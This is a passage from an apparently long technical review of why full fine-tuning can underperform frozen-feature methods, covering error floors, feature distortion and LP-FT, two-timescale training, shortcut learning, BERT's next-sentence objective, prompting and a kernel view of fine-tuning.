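In a deep network, fine-tuning also rescales the pretrained part. As the number of layers grows, the scaling factor approaches the ratio of the target's length to the source's length, both measured within the directions the examples span. Shachaf and colleagues prove that if the two vectors point the same way, an infinitely deep linear network has zero error after a single example. The error therefore depends on the distance between the tasks in a shallow network, but on their difference in direction in a very deep one. Tahir and colleagues give both vectors length one, so they don't see this effect. In that case, the two fine-tuning results agree when there is no label noise.

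The error of fine-tuning also depends on the spread of the target inputs. Shachaf and colleagues compared equally distant pairs of tasks whose inputs had 1,000 dimensions, 50 of which varied much more than the rest. When the tasks differed only in those 50 dimensions, fine-tuning did worse with very few examples, but its error fell to zero well before 1,000 examples. On pairs of handwritten digits, an error bound that accounted for this spread explained 89% of the variation in accuracy with 15 examples, while the plain distance between the tasks explained 68%.

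They also prove an extreme case of the error floor. If a deep linear network starts pretraining from suitably balanced, very small weights and just its first layer is then frozen, it can learn only multiples of the pretraining function, even though all the later layers can change. In their simulations, the frozen network's error stayed constant as target data increased. They suggest using larger starting weights or pretraining on several tasks, because either should leave more than one direction in the frozen layer.

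### What happens when pretraining keeps other features

The sin²θ floor applies only when pretraining discards every feature but one. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, study the case where it discards less. Their "fine-tuning" is mostly training a new readout on frozen features, which is normally called feature extraction.

They describe similarity by the alignment α, which equals cosθ when the vectors have equal length. In the extreme case, with unlimited pretraining data, they obtain an error of 1 − α², the same floor as sin²θ. With less extreme pretraining, the features keep all the input directions but amplify the source direction by an amount χ. Without label noise and with fewer examples than dimensions, the error of a frozen backbone is then

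(1 − γ)[1 − α²q(2 − q)], where q = χγ/(1 + χγ).

This error has no floor, since it falls to zero as the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions. At 60 degrees, with 100 examples, 500 dimensions and χ = 10, it is 0.62. Without noise, a backbone that kept only the source feature would have an error of about 0.76 when frozen and 0.80 after fine-tuning. A frozen backbone from gentler pretraining can therefore do better than both, so a high floor may be due more to the pretraining than to freezing.

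Too little pretraining data can also set a minimum error, because the features capture a random direction along with the true one. Suppose the number of pretraining examples is a fraction ν₁ of the number of dimensions, and the target task does not overlap with the random direction. In the extreme case of pretraining, Lauditi and colleagues find an error of 1 − ν₁α². With half as many examples as dimensions, this error is 0.5 even if the pretraining and target tasks are identical (α = 1). If the target task does overlap with the random direction, pretrained features can become worse than unpretrained ones as target data increases, even when pretraining is less extreme.

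Lauditi and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They pretrained a two-layer network to separate aeroplanes from cars, then used its frozen features to separate aeroplanes from trucks. Stronger feature learning in pretraining lowered the error when there were few target images, but the advantage shrank as the number of images grew. In another test, they pretrained on 10,000 images of cars and birds, then trained all the weights on 200 images of ships and trucks. Pretraining helped at every strength of feature learning they tried in the second stage. These results support the predictions about small datasets, but they don't demonstrate an error floor, because the frozen networks' errors converged as the data grew instead of levelling off at different values.

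Tahir and colleagues come closer to demonstrating this in nonlinear networks. Their target function was a sum of 100 simple nonlinear units, and they pretrained on the same function with some units removed. The more units they removed, the larger the part of the target that frozen features couldn't express. With enough data, the size of this part predicted well when training from scratch would overtake frozen features. When 90% of the units were missing, frozen features did worse than training from scratch at nearly every dataset size. Adding a penalty during pretraining that kept the weights closer to their random starting values prevented this.

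The angle between two tasks' relevant input directions also leaves out much of what makes the tasks similar. Lauditi and colleagues found that pretraining on a linear function helped a network learn the square of that function. But pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial didn't help it learn a second-degree one, even though the alignment between the relevant input directions was 0.8. They suggest that the features learned on the harder task contained fine detail that the easier task didn't need.

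### Whether fine-tuning learns the missing features

In the cases so far, fine-tuning could learn a missing feature whenever the data revealed it. Anguita and colleagues show that this also depends on the network's starting weights. In their model, each input dimension has its own hidden weight and output weight, whose product determines how much that dimension contributes to the answer. Pretraining leaves large hidden weights on the dimensions it used. Anguita and colleagues then reset the output weights and train all the weights on the target task.

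When many solutions fit the target data, the hidden weights influence which one training finds. A dimension with a large hidden weight needs only a small change in its output weight to contribute, so the network tends to reuse it. The overall size of the original weights and their relative size in the two layers determine how strong this tendency is and whether training tends to find solutions that use few dimensions. Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes and compare them on three kinds of target task.

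| Regime | What fine-tuning does | Where it generalised best |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Learns a few features without favouring old ones | The target uses none of the pretrained features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Reuses old features with little change | The target uses all of the pretrained features |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Reuses old features and selects among them | The target uses a subset of the pretrained features |
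| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Neither favours old features nor selects a few | None of these three cases |

They also prove a trade-off between a network's preference for old features and its preference for using few features, so both can't be as strong as possible. This matters for the error floor because fine-tuning in the lazy regime that depends on pretraining may act much like a frozen backbone. All of the network's weights can change, but it makes little use of new features unless the target data require them.

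To test these ideas in a deep network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on 98 of the 100 classes of photographs in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two. They repeated this for 50 random pairs of classes. Smaller starting weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and larger weights throughout the network reduced it. A smaller output layer at the start of fine-tuning helped with intermediate amounts of data. After fine-tuning, the last layer's features occupied fewer dimensions, most of which the pretrained features had already occupied, as the theory predicts for the rich regime that depends on pretraining.

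Starting weights also affected the accuracy of the ResNet when it was fine-tuned on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and of Transformers that learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock). However, some differences between individual settings in the ResNet tests were inconsistent and not statistically significant, and the researchers didn't control how many features the tasks shared. The main comparisons are between fine-tuned networks, so they give only indirect evidence about the gap between fine-tuning and a frozen backbone.

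### A comparison on larger image networks

*AdapterTune* (Khazem, 2026) compares the two methods more directly. It adapts three Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, after pretraining on ImageNet's everyday photographs. On SVHN, a linear head on frozen features reached between 44.5% and 65.5% accuracy, while full fine-tuning reached about 97% with all three networks. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, many of which also appear in ImageNet, the frozen features gave higher accuracy with all three. With the largest network, they reached 93.3%, compared with 86.6% for full fine-tuning.

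One would expect this pattern if the frozen features included those useful for pets but lacked those useful for house numbers. But SVHN also has about 20 times as many training images as the pet dataset, so similarity and data size both favour fine-tuning on SVHN. Khazem also used the same learning rate and training length for every method, which may have suited full fine-tuning badly and exaggerated how far it fell behind on pets. Unsuitable settings for fine-tuning can't explain its lead of more than 30 points on SVHN, though.

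He also inserted small trainable modules between the frozen layers of the backbone. With the largest network, this raised accuracy to 97.5% on SVHN and 94.3% on pets, while training only about 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. So the backbone hadn't entirely lost the information that distinguishes house numbers. A linear head couldn't extract it from the original final features, but could after modest changes between the layers. This doesn't affect the practical choice between a linear head and fine-tuning, but it does mean that "missing" information is information a given head can't compute from the features.

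### How this fits the 2019 results

If frozen features lack what the target task needs, fine-tuning should help most on tasks unlike pretraining, as long as target data are plentiful. Peters and colleagues concluded the opposite. Their hardest result to reconcile with this explanation is that ELMo performed worse on MNLI when fine-tuned than when frozen, even though MNLI is large and they considered it distant from ELMo's pretraining.

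The difference in heads may explain part of the conflict. The linear model's floor applies to a linear head, but the large head on frozen ELMo could compute new features. Frozen ELMo may therefore have had a low floor, while the simpler head may have limited the fine-tuned version.

The 2019 tasks could instead count as scarce-data tasks, for which the linear model does produce the pattern that Peters and colleagues described. With 100 examples, fine-tuning beats feature extraction at 30 degrees and loses to it at 60. BERT's large gain on MRPC, which has only 3,700 examples, would fit this pattern if MRPC is close to BERT's pretraining. But the linear model defines data as scarce when there are fewer examples than input dimensions, and ELMo and BERT have no agreed equivalent of that threshold. Without one, the theory is compatible with a gain from fine-tuning that either rises or falls with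 similarity, so the 2019 scores can't test it.

The formulas also assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. In the linear model, fine-tuning corrects the old answer in the directions that the training examples span and leaves it unchanged in all other directions. This mixture does no special harm when new inputs resemble the training examples, but it could matter a lot when they don't.

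## Explanation two: full fine-tuning distorts good features

In the linear model of Tahir and colleagues, fine-tuning keeps the pretrained answer wherever the training examples give no information. A network with a new head has pretrained features but no pretrained answers, and the same head must turn those features into answers for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues proved that in this setting fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing on unfamiliar inputs, even if the pretrained features suit the task perfectly.

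### Why one head stops working for all inputs

The theory concerns a network of two linear layers. The backbone B turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into k features Bx, and the head v turns these into a prediction v·Bx. The correct answer is v⋆·B⋆x for both training and test inputs, so a single backbone and head could predict both correctly. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

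Suppose the prediction for a training input x is too low by r. A small step of gradient descent then changes the features of any other input u by an amount proportional to

r (x·u) v.

If u is perpendicular to x, then x·u is zero and the features of u stay the same. A step on many examples sums these terms, so an input perpendicular to every training input keeps its pretrained features throughout training, while the features of the training inputs change.

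The same step also changes the head. The two changes are linked because gradient flow keeps the difference vvᵀ − BBᵀ constant, by the same law that makes pretraining from very small weights discard features. A new head usually starts from zeros or random values, far from v⋆, so it has to change a lot, and the backbone changes with it. Training ends when the head fits the training inputs with their new features, but the perpendicular inputs still have their old features, which need a head close to v⋆.

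In a deep network, the split between inputs whose features change and inputs whose features don't is less sharp. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, derive the corresponding formula for a network that stays close to its linear approximation. Their formula replaces x·u with a kernel that measures how similarly a change in the backbone's weights would affect the features of the two inputs. The features of an unfamiliar input therefore change too, though usually less than those of the training inputs.

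### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and the network has a single pretrained feature that computes this sum. The feature weights are then (1, 1), and the ideal head weight is 1. All training inputs lie on the first axis, such as (1, 0), for which the correct answer is 1. The head weight starts at 0.

Linear probing trains only the head, which converges to 1. The network's predictions are then correct everywhere, including on the second axis, where it had no training examples.

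Fine-tuning also moves the first feature weight, b₁. It can't move the second, b₂, because every training input has a second coordinate of zero. The squared head minus the squared length of the feature weights starts at 0 − 2 and stays there:

v² − (b₁² + b₂²) = −2.

Since b₂ remains 1, this means v² = b₁² − 1. Training ends when the network fits the examples, which requires v·b₁ = 1. Combining the equations gives v⁴ + v² = 1, so the head ends near 0.79 and the feature weights near (1.27, 1). For the input (0, 1), the network predicts 0.79 instead of 1.

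Stopping sooner would not help, because the prediction for (0, 1) always equals the head, which rises from 0 to 0.79 and so is further from 1 earlier in training. If fine-tuning instead starts from the probed head, v = 1, the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change and the prediction for (0, 1) is correct.

The size of the error depends on the length of the pretrained features. If the features start at (10, 10), the ideal head is 0.1, and the head can reach that value while the features barely change. The final prediction for (0, 1) is 0.99995. If the features start at (0.1, 0.1), the prediction is only 0.10. Long features put this small network in the lazy regime, where distortion is negligible.

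### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove that, at every moment of fine-tuning,

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ].

If the pretrained features are good, the new head starts out wrong, and the test inputs include directions missing from the training data, then the out-of-distribution error never falls below a certain positive amount.

| Quantity | Meaning |
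|---|---|
| L_ood | Mean squared error on the out-of-distribution test inputs |
| σ_min(Σ) | Average squared size of the test inputs along the direction where it is smallest |
| cos θ_max | How far the pretrained features extend into directions missing from training, for the combination of features that does so least |
| k | Number of features |
| φ | How wrong the head is at the start, where φ² = \|(v₀·v⋆)² − (v⋆·v⋆)²\| and v₀ is the starting head |
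| ‖w⋆‖ | Length of w⋆, the weights that give the correct answer directly from the input |
| ε | Distance between the pretrained features and the ideal ones, ignoring rotations |

The theorem assumes features of length one. If we rescale the example above to meet this assumption and let the test inputs vary equally in both directions, the bound is about 0.24 and the actual root-mean-square error is 0.375.

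The term −ε makes the bound weaker as the features get worse, and with poor enough features the bound drops below zero and rules nothing out. Kumar and colleagues couldn't prove that worse features raise the minimum error, because errors from pretraining and fine-tuning might cancel, although they think this is unlikely.

Because a lower bound on one method's error doesn't show that the other is better, a second theorem compares them. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of linear probing's out-of-distribution error to fine-tuning's approaches zero. The theorem requires the training data to span more than k directions but fewer than d − k. On in-distribution inputs, fine-tuning generally still does better when the features are imperfect.

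The first theorem applies whenever test inputs fall outside the span of the training examples. Kumar and colleagues note that this can happen even when the training and test data come from the same distribution, if there are very few training examples. They cite a 2019 comparison by Kornblith, Shlens and Le, in which linear probing could outperform fine-tuning with very little data, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

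### Linear probing before fine-tuning

If a bad starting head causes the distortion, one remedy is to find a good head first. LP-FT trains a linear probe on the frozen features, then fine-tunes the whole network from there. Others had used this two-step method, but Kumar and colleagues were the first to propose it for improving out-of-distribution accuracy.

They prove that LP-FT has no out-of-distribution error if the pretrained features are perfect. In that case, the head is already correct after linear probing and every gradient is zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. They have no corresponding guarantee for imperfect features, so the support for LP-FT in realistic cases is experimental.

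### Experiments on image networks

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on six image classification tasks with ten shifted test sets. For most tasks they used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. It was usually pretrained with either MoCo-v2, which learns to match altered copies of the same unlabelled image, or CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. On ImageNet they used a Vision Transformer pretrained with CLIP.

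They tried six learning rates for fine-tuning and several penalty strengths for the probe, ran each setting three times, and chose among them by in-distribution accuracy. On ImageNet, they tried three learning rates and ran each once.

| Training images | Shifted test images | Fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3 | 82.7 | +9.6 |
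| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a close replica | 71.5 | 69.7 | +1.8 |
| Entity-30 | Other subtypes of the same 30 categories | 60.7 | 63.2 | −2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another set of photographs | 82.4 | 85.1 | −2.7 |
| Living-17 | Other subtypes of the same 17 animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | −4.4 |
| FMoW, satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | −4.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 40.5 | 46.4 | −5.9 |
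| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, unusually hard photographs | 27.8 | 45.7 | −17.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, artworks and other renditions | 52.4 | 70.6 | −18.2 |
| DomainNet, sketches | Photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 | −24.2 |

Fine-tuning averaged 59.3% on the shifted test sets, against 66.2% for linear probing. It averaged 85.1% in-distribution, against 82.9% for linear probing. Fine-tuning won on only two of the shifted sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. The theory would predict this, because these are the two sets designed to resemble the original data closely.

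Three of the ten test sets, all evaluated with CLIP-pretrained networks, account for most of the average gap. Fine-tuning lost on five other sets by 2.5 to 5.9 points. The DomainNet result is also harder to interpret, because fine-tuning did worse than probing even on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images may have been too small.

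LP-FT had the best averages, 85.7% in-distribution and 68.9% out-of-distribution. A comparison on CIFAR-10 suggests that its advantage on shifted data was not simply a result of being better in general. When Kumar and colleagues compared LP-FT and full fine-tuning at points in training where both scored 97.2% in-distribution, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

LP-FT doesn't always close the whole out-of-distribution gap between fine-tuning and probing. On Living-17 with CLIP pretraining, it closed 86% of the gap for a ResNet-50 and 75% for a Vision Transformer.

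### Do the networks fail for the predicted reason?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning does worse because it goes on for too long and overfits, rather than because it distorts features. They chose each method's settings, and fine-tuning's stopping point, by accuracy on the shifted data itself. This is impossible in real use, but it gives fine-tuning its best chance. Fine-tuning's average accuracy rose to 61.3%, still below linear probing's 67.1%.

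The test supports the theory, though less strongly than it appears to from the averages. The fine-tuning scores on the four ImageNet test sets didn't change. On the other six sets, the average gap shrank from 4.8 points to 2.9, and on the satellite images fine-tuning overtook probing, 40.2% to 37.1%.

They also measured how far the features moved. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them far less, by 0.0011 and 0.0009. Across five datasets and both methods, the in-distribution features moved further in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was full fine-tuning on the satellite images.

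The difference is in the predicted direction but modest. In the linear model, some features don't move at all, whereas on Living-17 the out-of-distribution features moved 89% as far as the in-distribution features. The measurements are consistent with the mechanism, but they don't show that such a small imbalance caused the loss of accuracy.

The theory also requires good features. Kumar and colleagues tested this by starting from MoCo-v1, an older pretraining method with 10% lower accuracy on ImageNet. Their results on the shifted Living-17 images for all four backbones follow.

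| Pretrained backbone | Linear probing (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 66 | 71 | +5 |
| ResNet-50 with CLIP | 78.6 | 67.3 | −11.3 |
| ResNet-50 with MoCo-v2 | 82.2 | 77.8 | −4.4 |
| Vision Transformer with CLIP | 87.6 | 81.5 | −6.1 |

Fine-tuning did better with the worst features and worse with the other three. Kumar and colleagues also say that the gap grows as features improve, but these four results don't support that. The largest gap occurred with the second-worst features, as measured by linear probe performance.

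The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how much out-of-distribution accuracy fine-tuning loses. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a CLIP-pretrained Vision Transformer on five datasets with shifted test sets. Plain stochastic gradient descent averaged 67.9% accuracy out-of-distribution. Switching to AdamW added 8.1 points, and freezing only the first layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, added 8.0. So excessive change in one layer, and not only a new head, may cause a poor out-of-distribution score.

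### What this means for similarity between tasks

The shift in these results is between the target task's training and test data. Pretraining matters because the results depend on good features. In the theorem, ε is small only if the pretrained features overlap almost completely with what the target task needs, for both training and test inputs. Kumar and colleagues expect this when pretraining has covered both kinds of input, so they chose a backbone pretrained on satellite images for the satellite task and CLIP, which was trained on drawings as well as photographs, for DomainNet. They say that fine-tuning might have beaten feature extraction on the satellite images if they had started from a model pretrained on ImageNet.

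Distortion should therefore do the most harm when pretraining closely matches the target task and the test data differ greatly from the training data. When the match is poor, the minimum error achievable with frozen features matters more, and fine-tuning may do better even on shifted data. This is roughly the reverse of what Peters and colleagues concluded. But their test sets resembled their training sets, and in that setting the theory gives no reason to expect fine-tuning to do worse when data are plentiful. Like the missing-features explanation, the theory can't readily explain why fine-tuning hurt ELMo on MNLI. Kumar and colleagues describe the ELMo results as the one notable exception to the evidence that fine-tuning does better in-distribution.

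Researchers sometimes attribute a loss to distortion without testing for it. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares fine-tuning with frozen probes on networks that process electrical signals from the brain. Fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions. The network EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions and averaged a 5.1-point loss across all 24, while CBraMod gained in 19 of 25. The researchers think a random head distorted good features, which is plausible because the target datasets were small. But they didn't try LP-FT or any other remedy, so the results don't show whether distortion or some other difference between the networks caused the losses.

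### When the target task needs a new feature

LP-FT works perfectly in theory when the pretrained features are perfect, but then there is no reason to fine-tune. Ren and colleagues studied the more common case, where the features are useful but need some adapting. They show that the features move, on average, by at most a constant times the initial energy, their term for the average gap between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct labels when fine-tuning begins. Long probing can shrink this gap until the features hardly move. When they transferred a ResNet-50 from ImageNet to STL, they got the best accuracy by stopping the probe before it converged. They advise tuning the length of probing, and probing less when the features need to change more.

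Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, ask how a network can learn a missing feature without damaging the others. In their model the correct answer is a sum of m + 1 terms,

y = σ(x·w₁⋆) + … + σ(x·w_{m+1}⋆),

where σ(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Each term is one feature. Pretraining has already found the first m, and the network has one spare hidden unit, with tiny random weights, that must learn the last.

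Linear probing can't supply the missing feature, so it partly compensates by giving the old features output weights that differ from the correct value of 1. Once full fine-tuning begins and the spare unit starts to learn, those output weights have to move back to 1. The hidden weights can also change during this time, so the old features drift. LP-FT therefore delays the distortion but doesn't prevent it.

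Two-timescale training, their alternative, gives the head a much higher learning rate than the backbone. In the limit they analyse, the head always fits the current features as well as possible, while the hidden weights move slowly. Each hidden unit's weight vector then keeps a constant length and turns at a rate inversely proportional to the square of that length. The spare unit's vector is very short, so it turns very fast and can find the missing feature before the old ones have moved noticeably.

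Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with high probability, this procedure recovers the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, however many features the network already has. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m times d examples. Their proof assumes that the features are perpendicular to one another and that d is large compared with m².

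They then simulated 20 known features and one missing one, with 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. LP-FT's test error was lowest after 160 passes through the data and then rose. At that point it hadn't yet learned the missing feature, and by the time it had, the known ones had deteriorated. Full fine-tuning did worse, and the linear probe levelled off at a higher error than the best methods reached. Two-timescale training, with a learning rate a thousand times higher for the head, learned the missing feature and kept the others almost intact, although it needed many more passes.

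They measured the damage by refitting the head to the pretraining task and recording the remaining error. This is more informative than how far the features moved, because it excludes any change that a new head can undo. On this measure, LP-FT distorted the old features about as much as full fine-tuning did. Predictions worsened even when the features moved very little, with a cosine of about 0.997 between an old feature and its fine-tuned version.

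Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights also worked. This method, L2-SP, adds a term to the training error proportional to ‖B − B₀‖², the squared distance from the starting weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) recommended it as the standard baseline for transfer learning in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. L2-SP suits this problem because the spare unit starts near zero, so it can turn in any direction with little penalty and rely on a large output weight to make up for its size. Boursier and Flammarion penalised only the hidden weights, and penalising the head as well made the results much worse.

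Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite order on the shifted Living-17 images. LP-FT reached 82.6% there, against 80.4% with a learning rate ten times higher for the head and 80.0% with a penalty on moving the backbone. Both alternatives beat ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 77.7%. A factor of ten may be too small. In the two-dimensional example, that factor raises the final prediction for (0, 1) from 0.79 to 0.96, and a factor of a thousand raises it to 0.9995. Living-17 also consists of ImageNet images, on which the backbone was pretrained, so it probably required few new features. The measurements differ too, because Boursier and Flammarion tested on data like the training data rather than on shifted data.

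Their main simulation also starts from weights that represent the old features exactly. When they pretrained a network of 100 hidden units in the ordinary way and fine-tuned it on 8,000 examples, two-timescale training and L2-SP again learned the new feature with little distortion. LP-FT distorted the old features less than full fine-tuning did, so their near-tie in the main simulation may occur only because of its idealised start. No one has shown that this ranking of methods holds for large networks on real data.

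A penalty that keeps the backbone close to its pretrained weights can also preserve features that don't suit the target task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) reports that one such penalty, L2-SP, beat an ordinary penalty on large weights on Caltech, a dataset close to ImageNet, but did worse on datasets chosen for being unlike ImageNet. This is consistent with the idea that preserving features helps mainly when they already fit the target task.

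### Shortcuts and measures other than accuracy

Fine-tuning may also fail on shifted data because it learns a shortcut. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features, such as background or texture, even when more complex ones would generalise better. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) tested this with images that joined a CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determined the label, but in training each class nearly always appeared with its own digit. The test images paired digits at random with photographs from STL instead of CIFAR-10.

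When the digit matched the class in 95% of training pictures, fine-tuning scored 60.2% on this test, linear probing 79.1% and LP-FT 84.2%. When it matched in 99%, fine-tuning fell to 36.3%, while the other two scored about 78%. The fine-tuned network had learned to rely on the digit. Like distortion, this change to the features helps on the training data and hurts elsewhere, but it doesn't depend on a poor starting head. If the linear probe relies on the digit, LP-FT starts from a head that does too.

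Trivedi and colleagues also repeated part of the earlier comparison on real images, with further safety tests. One of these measured adversarial accuracy, which is accuracy on images with tiny changes designed to mislead the network. They measured drift with CKA, where a lower score means more drift.

| Training images | Method | In-distribution (%) | Out-of-distribution (%) | Adversarial (%) | CKA |
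|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | 91.4 | 81.9 | 0.0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 95.4 | 87.5 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | LP-FT | 94.4 | 86.8 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| DomainNet | Linear probing | 89.1 | 80.1 | 17.7 | 1 |
| DomainNet | Fine-tuning | 76.1 | 45.2 | 41.6 | 0.61 |
| DomainNet | LP-FT | 89.9 | 79.9 | 19.3 | 0.92 |
| Living-17 | Linear probing | 95.2 | 81.2 | 23.5 | 1 |
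| Living-17 | Fine-tuning | 95.2 | 71.7 | 15.6 | 0.78 |
| Living-17 | LP-FT | 96.4 | 82.6 | 21.4 | 0.99 |

The results for DomainNet and Living-17 agree with those of Kumar and colleagues, but the results for CIFAR-10 don't. The out-of-distribution column averages CIFAR-10.1 and STL, and fine-tuning beat linear probing on both, whereas Kumar and colleagues found that it did worse on STL with the same kind of backbone. Differences in training can evidently reverse a gap of a few points on STL.

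No method was best on every safety test. Averaged over the three datasets, LP-FT ranked first for accuracy on ordinary, shifted and corrupted images. Fine-tuning ranked first for adversarial accuracy and for calibration (how closely the network's confidence matched its accuracy) on shifted images. Linear probing ranked first for calibration on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning separated unrelated images from real test images perfectly, while the other two methods did little better than chance.

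To improve LP-FT, Trivedi and colleagues changed how they trained the probe. In one version, they penalised the probe if small changes to the features could alter its predictions, which should discourage reliance on a single simple feature. On CIFAR-10, this raised LP-FT's accuracy from 94.4% to 96.1% in-distribution and from 86.8% to 89.0% out-of-distribution. The CKA score stayed at about 0.78, so the gain did not come from changing the features less.

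## Explanation three: the target task fits the pretraining objective

A network pretrained to fill in missing words needs little further training to complete "I loved every minute. It was ___" with "great" rather than "terrible". If a target task can take the same form as pretraining, the network starts close to the right answers, and small changes to its weights should be enough. Otherwise, fine-tuning has to change the network more, often with only a few thousand examples, and may do worse than using the pretrained features unchanged. This explanation is the closest to that of Peters and colleagues, who credited BERT's gains on sentence pairs to its pretraining on predicting whether one passage follows another.

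### Next-sentence prediction

The passage-order task is called next-sentence prediction. BERT receives two passages; half of the time the second followed the first in the corpus, and the rest of the time it came from elsewhere in the corpus. Every input begins with a special marker, and a small output layer uses the marker's final feature vector to classify the pair. Devlin and colleagues report that BERT reached 97–98% accuracy on this task.

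Fine-tuning on a sentence-pair task uses the same layout, and the new output layer reads the same vector. BERT has already learned to store information about how two passages relate in that vector, so fine-tuning might only have to adapt that information from predicting whether B follows A to predicting whether B means the same as A. Devlin and colleagues note that the vector isn't a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, which could be a reason not to freeze BERT. But the large head that Peters and colleagues put on frozen BERT read the features of every word, so it didn't depend on this vector.

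The task may also teach little about meaning. A random passage is usually about a different subject, so BERT could do well by recognising topics. That would help little on MRPC, where both sentences usually report the same news.

Devlin and colleagues tested the objective by pretraining BERT-base without it. They also pretrained a version that predicts each word from the words before it instead of filling in hidden words. These are the fine-tuned scores on the development sets:

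| Dataset | Full BERT | No next-sentence prediction | Left-to-right, no next-sentence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 88.4 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| MRPC | 86.7 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 92.1 |

Next-sentence prediction helped most on QNLI. On MRPC, where BERT had gained most from fine-tuning, removing next-sentence prediction lowered the score by 0.2 points, which is less than one of the 408 development pairs. Changing to left-to-right prediction lowered it by another nine points. If BERT's pretraining suited it to MRPC, the main reason was probably that it used context on both sides of a word.

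Even the loss on QNLI may not be due to the objective. In *RoBERTa* (2019), Liu, Ott and colleagues repeated the test with their own version of BERT-base. It scored 84.0 on MNLI when pretrained with next-sentence prediction, and 84.7 when pretrained without it on unbroken text from single documents. Scores on two question-answering datasets also rose slightly, while the SST-2 score fell by 0.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that Devlin and colleagues may have removed the objective but kept feeding the model pairs of segments. *XLNet* (2019) also reports no consistent benefit from next-sentence prediction.

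Liu and colleagues then trained a larger model, RoBERTa, without next-sentence prediction. After fine-tuning, it scored 90.9 on MRPC and 92.4 on STS-B, compared with 88.0 and 90.0 for BERT-large. This shows that a network can be fine-tuned well on sentence pairs without that objective. But RoBERTa was also trained on ten times as much text and for much longer, so its higher scores don't show that dropping the objective was harmless for these two tasks. The controlled comparison didn't include either task.

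None of these experiments tested frozen features, so they show how the objective affects fine-tuned scores but not the gap between the methods. The MRPC scores still limit how much of that gap the objective could explain. Frozen BERT scored 83.3 on the development set in the 2019 study, 3.4 points below fine-tuned BERT. Fine-tuning reached 86.5 without next-sentence prediction, so the objective could account for the whole gap only if removing it from pretraining raised the frozen score by about three points. That would be odd if the objective prepares BERT for the task, as this explanation assumes.

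### Prompts

Researchers can make the target task match the pretraining objective more closely by rewriting the task. In prompt-based fine-tuning, for example, they might add "It was ___" to a film review and have the network's original output layer score "great" and "terrible" as candidates for the blank. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) compared this method with fine-tuning through a new head. Prompts did better on every task but one, and the advantage was typically equivalent to hundreds of extra training examples.

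As *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) points out, a prompt makes the task match pretraining, but it also removes most or all of the randomly initialised weights. The benefit of prompting could therefore come from avoiding a badly initialised head, which is the cause of damage in the distortion theory.

### Fine-tuning as a kernel method

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give a mathematical account of why a well-matched task might need only small updates. Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for input x with weights θ, and let θ₀ be the pretrained weights. If the weights stay close to θ₀, the output is approximately

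f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where the gradient ∇f lists how much the output would change with each weight. The kernel compares the gradients of two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

Suppose gradient descent takes a step of size η on a training example x′, and χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The weights change by −ηχ∇f(x′; θ₀), so the output for x changes by about −ηχK(x, x′). If two film reviews have similar gradients, correcting the output for one also changes the output for the other.

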